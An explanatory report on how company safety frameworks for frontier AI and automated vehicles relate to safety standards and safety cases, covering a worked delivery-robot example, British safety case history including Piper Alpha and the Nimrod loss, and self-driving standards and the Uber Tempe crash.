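# Harmonising company safety frameworks with external standards for safety assurance

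## What company safety frameworks, standards and safety cases are

A company safety framework is a developer's own written rules for assessing the risk of a system and deciding whether to develop, release or withdraw it. A standard is a document of requirements or guidance that a recognised body issues after its members agree on the text. Harmonisation means making company rules, standards and laws compatible, so that the same terms, criteria and evidence can be used for all three.

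The need for it has arisen with two kinds of autonomous system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous system as one that can take decisions free from direct human control. The first kind is the automated vehicle, which drives itself within set conditions of road, weather and speed. The second is the frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The definition fits a frontier model well when it works for hours as an agent, writing and running software without anyone approving each step, but only loosely when it just answers questions.

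Older safety standards gave the developers of both little help. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, say this is because engineers wrote the standards when most systems were closed and had little automation. Companies therefore wrote their own rules, and the rules differ. One vehicle company might compare its crash rate with that of human drivers while another counts how many test scenarios its software passes, and both could then announce that their vehicles are safe. Regulators and other road users would have no way to compare the two claims.

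A company safety framework for frontier AI models is called a frontier AI framework. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* describes it as a safety and security protocol against catastrophic risks. Most of these frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards when reached. Each developer chooses its own thresholds.

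### Standards

The best-known issuers of safety standards include ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), the British body BSI and the American UL. Committees draft the standards, and many of their members are experts from the industry concerned. Adler and Klaes (2022) note in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that taking part requires time and effort, which large organisations can spare more easily than small ones.

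Committees work by consensus, which does not require unanimity but does, under ISO/IEC procedures, call for "the resolution of substantial objections". The World Trade Organization's treaty on standards and technical regulations, the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, includes a code of good practice. A standards body that accepts the code must open each draft to comment for at least 60 days, unless an urgent problem of safety, health or environment justifies a shorter period, and must take the comments into account.

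Standards are voluntary in themselves. The WTO treaty uses the word only for voluntary documents and calls mandatory ones "technical regulations". However, a standard can become part of a regulation. In the United States, according to the Standards Portal website, an agency may incorporate a standard in a regulation without change or refer to it by title. The standard then binds companies to the same extent as the regulation.

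Product standards set properties of what is sold, such as a top speed or a stopping distance, while process standards set out how the developer must work, including which analyses to carry out, in what order, and what records to keep. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions in electronic and software systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars, are largely process standards. Under IEC 61508, an engineer rates the risk that a failure would create, uses a table to convert the ratings into a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and then consults further tables for development measures suitable for that level.

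Adler and Klaes doubt that this scheme can be extended to machine learning. At SIL 4 a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, while in 2022 they estimated the error rate of models for common classification tasks at between one in 10 and one in 1,000. A more fundamental problem is that the SIL probabilities apply only to random hardware faults, and the standards contain no metric for how well the listed software measures work. Without one, a committee cannot show that a new table of machine-learning measures would be as effective as the existing table for ordinary code.

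Guidance explains how to do something without obliging anyone to do it. For example, the SACE document sets out 31 activities in eight stages, and its opening page describes the material "as guidance only". The distinction between guidance and requirements can be unclear, since Hawkins and colleagues still use "shall" for the elements that a developer following the method must include. Drafters of the United Nations vehicle rules separated the two by preparing an interpretation document. According to a summary on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, this document gives explanations and examples "without introducing new obligations".

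### Safety management systems and safety cases

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system's risk is low enough. Much of it relies on two instruments, one covering the organisation and the other the product.

A safety management system is the set of arrangements a company uses across the organisation to find, control and monitor safety risks over a product's life. It typically includes a log of known hazards, a named person with authority to stop a release, regular audits and a way to report incidents. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A company can have an excellent safety management system and still build a dangerous system, so neither replaces the other.

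The UN rules on automated driving, which governments adopted on 24 June 2026, require manufacturers to have audited safety management systems that cover the full life cycle, UN News (2026) reported. Manufacturers must also use a safety case to show that their driving systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), contrasts this approach with a single performance metric that every vehicle would have to meet.

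A safety case adds explicit reasoning to compliance with a process standard. Adler and Klaes observe that an auditor can check every document a standard calls for while the argument that those documents show the product is safe stays implicit. This does little harm as long as the product resembles the ones the standard's committee had in mind, but otherwise somebody has to write the argument out to see where it fails.

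Bloomfield and Rushby (2025, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*) want a finished safety case to support separate judgements of how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. For example, an engineer might claim a failure rate below one in a billion per hour and be 95 per cent sure of the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also insist that both judgements concern the system in its surroundings, because that is where the hazards lie. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane. This approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model because its developer does not know all the settings in which people will use it.

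### A safety case for a delivery robot

For example, a hypothetical company wants to run a small wheeled robot that carries groceries along the pavements of one town, day and night, at no more than 6 kilometres an hour.

The top claim, which follows a pattern that Hawkins and colleagues suggest, is that the robot is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The claim is meaningless without its context, which consists of descriptions of the robot and of the pavements and weather it can handle (rain but no snow), and a definition of "sufficiently safe". That definition is the risk criterion, the level of severity and likelihood at which the company and the town will accept the risk. Suppose they accept no more than two serious injuries per million deliveries.

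The argument then splits in two, one branch for operation inside those conditions and one for operation outside them. The first branch needs a list of hazards, among them hitting a pedestrian, tipping off a kerb and a battery fire, and a sub-claim that the company has dealt with each. The company allots half its risk allowance, one serious injury per million deliveries, to hitting a pedestrian, and supports that figure with three further sub-claims:

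- somebody steps into the robot's path at most once in 10 deliveries;
- the robot fails to stop at most once in 1,000 such encounters;
- a collision at this speed causes a serious injury at most once in 100 times.

Multiplying the three figures gives 1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. Video from a pilot scheme, in which a minder walked behind the robot, supports the first figure, and crash-dummy tests support the third.

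For the second, the company staged 3,000 encounters with volunteers, and the robot stopped every time. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 successes would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5 per cent, so the company can be roughly 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than that. Bloomfield and Rushby would separate the measured claim, that the robot stopped in 3,000 trials, from the useful claim, that it stops for pedestrians in this town. Getting from the first to the second takes a further argument that the trials resembled the town.

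A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an argument step or a piece of evidence, and this step may have one. At night the robot finds people with an infrared camera. Adler and Klaes describe a factory sensor of this type that works only if a worker's body heat shows through the clothes. Suppose the volunteers all wore light jackets. If padded winter coats made the robot miss one person in 50, the calculation would give 20 serious injuries per million deliveries, twenty times the allotted figure.

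According to Bloomfield and Rushby, in a finished case the developer has either refuted each defeater or accepted it as residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The company could repeat the trials with padded coats and perhaps find no effect. It could also add a second kind of sensor, or change the context of the claim by stopping night deliveries in winter. Restricting what people wear would be possible for workers in a factory but hardly for pedestrians in a town. Accepting twenty times the allotted risk would make the criterion meaningless.

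The second branch covers snow that starts halfway through a delivery. The robot has to recognise that it is outside its operating conditions, pull over and call a human operator. But stopping can create a new hazard, because a stationary robot on a narrow pavement may force a wheelchair user into the road. The engineers then have to return to the list and start again from there.

### Two notations

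Safety cases for real systems can be very long, and engineers commonly draw them as diagrams. The two dominant notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE). Researchers at the University of York created GSN in the early 1990s, and a group of users now maintains it through the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). The consultancy Adelard developed CAE and presents it in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*.

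| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal, a rectangle | Claim | The robot stops for pedestrians |
| Reasoning | Strategy, a parallelogram | Argument (optional) | Multiply the three rates |
| Evidence | Solution, a circle | Evidence | Report on the 3,000 trials |
| Setting | Context, a rounded box | Text inside the claim | Town pavements, no snow |
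| Unproved premise | Assumption, an oval marked A | No separate element | Body heat shows through clothing |

GSN also has two kinds of arrow. A solid arrowhead means that one element supports another, and a hollow one points to context. Arrows may not form a loop, so a claim cannot support itself. A hollow diamond marks a claim that the author has left undeveloped. The 2021 version added symbols for defeaters, which are challenges to an argument.

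GSN and the closely related claim tree differ little in practice. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats them as two similar ways of explaining how evidence supports a top-level claim. Neither makes a weak argument stronger, and the SCSC standard warns that using GSN does not establish that what it depicts is true. Its benefit is that assessors can find the doubtful step sooner and argue about it.

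### Four ways a law can use outside practice

Lawmakers who want to draw on standards or on companies' own methods have four main devices.

The lightest requirement is disclosure. Under the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), part of the state law SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The section leaves the choice of standard to the developer. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature said that it aimed to increase transparency and that collective safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care".

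Under a presumption of conformity, the law states a goal in general terms, and whoever meets a recognised standard counts as having met the law. For example, the European Machinery Directive contains essential health and safety requirements, and makers can show that they comply by following harmonised standards, the ones recognised for that purpose. Schneider and colleagues explain that this lets the law stay stable and abstract while committees update the technical detail. The arrangement only works if a suitable standard exists. Adler and Klaes found that because the functional safety standards did not cover machine learning, a maker could hardly use them to show compliance for a robot with a learned safety function, even if the robot was safer than the machine it replaced.

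Under type approval, an authority examines a vehicle's design and any tests, audits or safety case the rules require, then gives or refuses permission to sell the vehicle. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the product meets the law, and the authority checks afterwards, if at all. The United States uses self-certification for cars and Europe uses type approval, which is one reason the UN drafted two parallel texts on automated driving. Self-certification allows a safety case to stay in the company's files until something goes wrong, whereas type approval requires an official to read it before the vehicle is sold.

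These mechanisms can be combined. Disclosure and presumption of conformity determine a standard's legal weight, while type approval and self-certification determine who checks the product and when. For example, a manufacturer may rely on a harmonised standard to certify its own machine.

### Three degrees of harmonisation

Suppose a second town wants the delivery robot. The two towns need at least a shared vocabulary, so that "serious injury" means the same thing in both. They may also share a risk criterion, with both accepting two serious injuries per million deliveries. And the second town may recognise the first town's evidence instead of asking the company to repeat the 3,000 trials.

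AI developers and safety engineers use some of the same terms differently, which causes misunderstandings. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that AI researchers use "safety" as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms. Engineers of critical systems use "safety" for the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and "security" for the harm its surroundings may do to the system. The two communities also use "hazard", "risk", "confidence" and "model" differently, so a developer and an assessor can accept the same sentence without agreeing on what it commits them to.

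Risk criteria are harder to share because they involve a political choice. Societies tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths in accidents caused by human drivers. Laws often leave part of the criterion open. California's definition of catastrophic risk, as Bloomberg Government summarises it, sets a severity threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage, but gives no figure for likelihood. Vehicle engineering and vehicle law define safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", which gives no figure for severity or likelihood.

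Mutual recognition of evidence has a long history in trade. WTO members must accept the results of one another's conformity assessments whenever possible, even where their procedures differ, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. They may first want proof that the foreign assessors are competent, which accreditation helps to show.

That trust comes more easily for a brake test than for a safety case, because two laboratories that measure the same stopping distance should get nearly the same number. Adler and Klaes took the idea of certification by assurance case (the general term that includes safety cases) to a workshop of industry, insurance and standards experts. One of the first problems to emerge was that different auditors might read the same case and reach different verdicts. Existing guidelines specified how to carry out the assessment,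 but not the conditions under which the auditor should accept the case.

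## Safety cases in British law and their critics, 1965–2011

Safety cases entered British law through the nuclear industry, where engineers began to write them in the 1950s (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020, *Safety Cases*). The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, passed eight years after the reactor fire at Windscale, made them part of nuclear site licensing.

Most other workplaces still had prescriptive regulation, which requires specific precautions, such as a fire door every 30 metres. Under a goal-based rule, the operator has to achieve a required result, such as everyone being able to leave the building before smoke fills the stairs, by choosing the means and showing that they work. An inspector can check door spacing with a tape measure, but needs engineering judgement to decide whether people would get out in time.

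British governments had written prescriptive safety rules industry by industry, usually after an accident, and could not keep up with new technology. In 1970 Lord Robens began a review of the whole system, and his committee's work led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The Act set general goals and protected people outside the workplace whom the work might harm, as well as workers. It did not require safety cases. However, high-risk industries widely adopted them to show that they complied, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying.

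### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and the oil and gas fires that followed destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who chaired the public inquiry, held that the people a failure would directly affect have to organise safety themselves. He saw a safety case as a way for the operator to show itself, as well as the authorities, that its activities were safe, and wanted it to be part of a "continuing dialogue" with the regulator. His recommendations led to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992.

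*Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) gives an example of a prescriptive regulation that seemed sensible but proved counterproductive, because focusing the available water where it mattered would have been much more effective. An operator with its own safety case could have tailored the precautions to its circumstances.

### Who writes, reviews and accepts a case

The details differ between industries, but a British safety case typically goes through these steps:

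1. The operator, often called the duty holder, describes the system, the people who will use it and the conditions of use.
2. Its engineers work with the people who run and maintain the equipment to list what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be.
3. They reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.
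4. They write the argument and collect the evidence, which can be vast, and summarise both in a shorter safety case report.
5. A reviewer who did not help to write the case looks for errors and gaps.
6. The regulator either grants permission to operate or asks for more analysis or more safeguards.
7. The operator revises the case whenever the equipment, its use or the knowledge of its hazards changes.

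The operator remains responsible for the risk after the regulator accepts the case. ALARP also leaves much for the operator to argue because, unlike the delivery robot's risk criterion, it sets no fixed number.

Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York who helped to develop Goal Structuring Notation, recommended starting the safety case early. In his scheme the developer writes a preliminary case once the requirements are known, an interim case after the initial design and an operational case just before the system enters use. A hazard found at the preliminary stage may require only a change to a drawing, while the same hazard found in a finished aircraft may mean rebuilding the aircraft or restricting how it flies.

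In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part of the work. The Military Aviation Authority considers this workable because commercial flying takes place in a stable and well-understood setting. Military flying lacks such a setting, and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) faces the further difficulty of both creating the risks and regulating them.

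### The Nimrod safety case

The MOD made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. By then the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, had been flying for about 30 years.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand, Afghanistan, soon after refuelling in the air. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The government commissioned an independent review from the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) traced the loss to design flaws that had lain dormant for decades.

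He thought it most likely that fuel had overflowed from a tank valve during refuelling, run back along the fuselage into a bay further aft and ignited on the cross-feed duct, a hot-air pipe. The military board of inquiry had considered a leak from a fuel coupling equally likely. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. On either account, fuel could reach a pipe at about 400 degrees, a hazard that a safety case should have dealt with.

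BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the case and the MOD's Nimrod project team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages of the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Military Aviation Authority lists the main errors:

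| Statement in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
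| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | There were 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and about one a fortnight by 2006 |

If the leak rate in the safety case was meant for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours, or about 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously. One year's maintenance records would have been enough to refute that rate.

The errors all arose because the people who flew and repaired the aircraft took no part in preparing the safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that few of the staff at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, knew the case existed. Any of them could have told the writers that the duct stayed hot in flight.

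All the organisations involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for so long, and that they were only documenting what they already knew. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the aircraft were ageing and the RAF had been using them much more heavily since the late 1990s.

BAE Systems, the MOD and QinetiQ could each have caught the mistakes. BAE Systems handed over reports in which 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and more than 30 per cent had no classification. The MOD accepted them with little challenge, and the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the review's finding that QinetiQ and the MOD "did not ask some intelligent questions".

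### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave used the term "paper safety" for a culture in which organisations produce documents about safety at the expense of actual safety. He thought that safety cases of this kind had become dangerous in themselves because they gave people false confidence. The Nimrod safety case, for example, wrongly stated that a bay had a fire suppression system. An engineer who read this would have had less reason to worry about a fire there, so the entry may have discouraged further thought about the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

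Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote the cases at great length, partly to justify their invoices. Trivial hazards received as much attention as catastrophic ones. Once finished, the cases went unused, and the Nimrod case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

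Witnesses had already made much the same criticisms of railway safety cases at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, so the problems were not peculiar to the armed forces. A railway inspector said that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

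Kelly's 2008 article *Are Safety Cases Working?* had described the same faults. One of the seven traps he listed was the "apologetic safety case", which engineers write after the design is fixed. By then a redesign is too expensive, so they look for reasons why each known defect is acceptable. Another was the illusion of pictures, in which a large, colourful diagram makes its makers and readers overconfident. Haddon-Cave had seen Goal Structuring Notation drawings that were yards long.

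### Leveson's objections and the risk case

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to the method itself in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main concern was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds and to discount the rest. Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, so she wanted them to look for ways it could be unsafe. She also objected that nobody had produced good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

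The Nimrod case fits the first objection well. Haddon-Cave had similarly written that safety cases tended to be self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people who wrote them argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" to make clear that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. A risk case would be short and easy to understand, and would give "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". The armed services would write it themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers.

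Under this proposal, the author would still be arguing in the system's favour. More radically, "risk case" can also mean an argument that the system is dangerous, which its developer must then answer. Someone writing such a case for the delivery robot would start from the claim that the robot will hit somebody, and so would have every reason to test it with padded winter coats, which the company's own engineers might never think of.

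Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at York, accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They reject some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers always leave safety cases until the end of development. They are right that developers do not always do this, but Kelly's article shows that it happened often enough to be a recognised problem.

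Defenders of safety cases have two better replies. One is to build the search for danger into the safety case. John McDermid and Kelly, both at York, advised Haddon-Cave that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should point out where more work is needed. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and want every case to include defeaters, which are doubts about its argument. Defeaters help only if somebody is motivated to find the awkward ones, and a developer with confirmation bias may list only weak doubts.

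The other reply concerns the burden of proof. The Military Aviation Authority compares a safety case to a case in court, except that nobody presumes the system innocent. If an investigator tries to show that an aircraft is dangerous and fails, the aircraft may be safe or the investigator may have missed something. Before anyone flies it, somebody has to argue that the investigation was good enough, and that argument is a safety case. So arguing that an aircraft is dangerous seems more useful as a test of a safety case than as a substitute for one.

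The British government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, and a new name for the safety case was one of the four it rejected, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years On From Haddon-Cave* (2014). The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* reports that the Defence Secretary rejected the change because he thought "safety case" was widely used and well understood in defence and civil industry, a new term would cause confusion, and the MOD could achieve the intent without one. He agreed that operators and maintainers should help write the cases, and accepted Haddon-Cave's definition for military aviation.

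*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which uses this history in a dispute over safety cases for AI, says that the MOD reviewed and rejected risk cases. This is too strong, because the Defence Secretary rejected the name but accepted most of the substance. He did not rule on the idea of arguing that a system is dangerous, which Haddon-Cave had not proposed. The old wording survives in the third issue of the aviation authority's manual, which defines a safety case as a valid case that a system "is safe for a given application".

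### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

The simplest evidence for safety cases is Zotov's observation that major accidents kept recurring in the North Sea oil industry until the safety case regime came in, and then ceased. However, the regime was not the only change after Piper Alpha. Responsibility for offshore safety also moved from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, and companies had just seen what a fire could do to a platform. Major accidents are also rare. If they had happened once every 15 years on average and nothing had improved, there would still be about a one in seven chance of 30 years without one.

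More systematic evidence is scarce. The main review that Habli and colleagues could find, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, extracted seven claims from published literature and from interviews in which practitioners reported their own experience, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and offer an efficient route to certification. But the literature contained very little systematic empirical work, and people who have spent years writing safety cases are likely to think well of them. Habli and colleagues describe published accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

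One of the few field studies of safety cases comes from healthcare. THIS Institute's *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety* evaluated a programme that ran from 2011 to 2016, the first documented attempt to apply safety cases to clinical pathways, the routes patients take through treatment. Such a study can show how staff use the method and where they struggle, but it cannot readily show an effect on accidents. A hospital team writing its first safety case is also in a very different position from a nuclear operator with decades of practice. Sujan (2016), who reviewed practice in six British industries, suggested that hospitals might do better to use safety cases to set out their risks than to prove to a regulator that care is acceptably safe.

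A controlled experiment would be the obvious next step, but it is hard to arrange because two teams would have to build the same system, one with a safety case and one without, and few managers would pay to do the work twice. Companies also seldom publish their safety cases or share the data behind them. The team without a safety case would need some other method, such as following a detailed prescriptive standard, which has equally little evidence behind it. Habli and colleagues frame the useful question as whether a safety case regime is better than the alternatives, and if so where, when and how.

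They propose testing rival explanations of how safety cases affect engineers. Writing the argument may help engineers understand their system better, or it may divert money and attention from other safety work. Researchers could look for signs of each effect by observing projects, for example by recording how often work on the case leads to a design change. This would be easier than waiting for accidents, but it would not show how much the changes reduced the risk.

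### What a safety case regime depends on

Until such studies exist, accident inquiries are the best guide. They are one-sided, because they examine safety cases only after an accident. Still, the inquiries into Ladbroke Grove and the Nimrod found similar weaknesses in different industries, and their findings suggest three conditions for a useful regime.

A goal-based regime needs a regulator that can judge an argument. Kelly warned that organisations widely recognise the skill of writing a safety case but often overlook the skill needed to criticise one. A regulator without that critical skill can only check that the right documents exist, which is the kind of prescriptive inspection that safety cases were meant to replace. The MOD responded to the Nimrod Review by setting up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010, with its own auditors and independence from the people who buy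 and fly the aircraft. But when the MAA External Audit Panel examined the authority about two years later, the authority had never been fully staffed.

The reviewer also has to be independent in practice as well as in title. QinetiQ was the independent reviewer for the Nimrod, but this made no difference. A reviewer needs enough time to examine the system as well as the documents, and enough standing to refuse to endorse a poor case. Going to a Nimrod and asking to see the fire suppression system in the bay would have exposed one of the worst errors.

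The operator has to keep a safety case up to date and compare its assumptions with experience. This is easier if the people who run the system own the case, and the MOD now gives ownership of an in-service aircraft's safety case to the duty holder responsible for operating the aircraft. The audit panel found that front-line crews and maintainers were increasingly involved, but it did not examine in detail whether the cases had become shorter.

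## Standards for self-driving vehicles, 2011–2022

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, came out in 2011, when self-driving cars were still experimental. It deals with functional safety, meaning that electronic systems work correctly and respond safely to faults. Engineers list the ways a function could fail and rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how easily the driver or other people could still avoid harm. As under IEC 61508, the ratings determine how strict development must be.

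The last scale, controllability, assumes a human driver. If cruise control fails to slow the car, an alert driver can brake, so engineers may rate the hazard lower. When nobody is at the wheel, they can instead rate hazards on the assumption that nobody in the car will intervene. However, no change to the ratings can make up for the fact that ISO 26262 covers only harm from faults, since a self-driving car can hit somebody even when nothing in it has failed.

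ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO issued it as a provisional specification, ISO/PAS 21448, in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. Adler and Klaes point out that the 2019 text covered driver assistance, where a human still supervises, and stated that higher levels of automation might need additional measures. The 2022 standard covers all levels of automation.

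### A pedestrian crossing at night

Suppose a car in self-driving mode hits a person who is pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. Whether either standard would have helped depends on the cause:

- **A loose connector cuts off the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.** Under ISO 26262, engineers would have listed this failure and designed a response, such as a backup sensor or an automatic stop. ISO 21448 does not deal with faults.
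- **Every part works, but the software takes the person for a parked car.** ISO 26262 has no fault to catch. Under ISO 21448, engineers should look for situations that confuse the software, then improve it or restrict where the car drives.
- **A safety driver, who should take over in an emergency, is watching a video.** ISO 21448 covers this if the engineers foresaw it as misuse. An ISO 26262 analysis could even hide the problem, if the engineers lowered a rating because they expected the driver to brake.
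- **Somebody deliberately blinds the lidar with a laser.** This is a matter for cybersecurity standards.

A developer that followed all these standards would still have to show that the car as a whole is safe. ISO 21448 also relies on engineers to think of the right situations, and nobody can list everything that might happen on a city street.

### Why test mileage is not enough

A simpler idea is to drive the cars until they have a convincing safety record. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a paper for the US research institute RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long that would take.

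Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles of driving. The method is the same as for the delivery robot's 3,000 trials. For 95 per cent confidence that a car is no worse than human drivers, with F as the human chance of a death in any one mile, the number of miles without a death, n, has to satisfy:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

Because F is tiny, n is very nearly ln 20 / F, which is 3.00 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The robot's developer needed far less testing because it only had to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 encounters, whereas human drivers cover about 92 million miles for each death.

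A test of 275 million miles is enough only if no one dies during it. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A car as safe as a human driver would have only a one in 20 chance of passing the 275-million-mile test, and a car ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. To measure a death rate near the human one to within 20 per cent, testers would have to wait for 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles of driving over 400 years.

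Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that models of this kind use a statistical distribution that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Kalra and Paddock use an approximation for the 8.8-billion-mile figure, but they reserve it for cases with more than 30 expected failures, and the 275-million-mile figure does not depend on it. Safety engineers already knew about the basic difficulty. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that the RAND work does not mention its two aerospace predecessors, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini, which were almost a quarter of a century older.

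A more serious problem for a test driver is that developers update the car's software far more often than once in 12.5 years. Miles driven with the old version count towards the new one only if someone can argue that the update made nothing worse.

Driving can still provide useful evidence about less severe harm. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same formula a fleet would need to drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches them, which 100 cars could do in around two months. But the developer has to argue that injuries and deaths are related in the same way for a machine as for human drivers before concluding that the cars will also kill fewer people. Simulations and track tests can supply many more dangerous encounters, but the developer also has to argue that they resemble real roads.

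Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need ways to demonstrate safety besides test-driving. Safety cases suited this need because they combine several kinds of evidence and state the assumptions that connect them. German carmakers and suppliers took this approach in a research project called Pegasus, building an elaborate framework of tests and simulations. Adler and Klaes note that the framework's purpose was to generate evidence for a safety argument.

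### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car in self-driving mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The table summarises the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

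| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
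| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency, then held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software ignored the woman's earlier positions, so it had trouble recognising that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking after false alarms. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. An ISO 26262-style search for faults would therefore have missed the problem, which was the kind that ISO 21448 addresses.

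The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber's Advanced Technologies Group employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 the group had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to switch off in self-driving mode, without fully replacing them.

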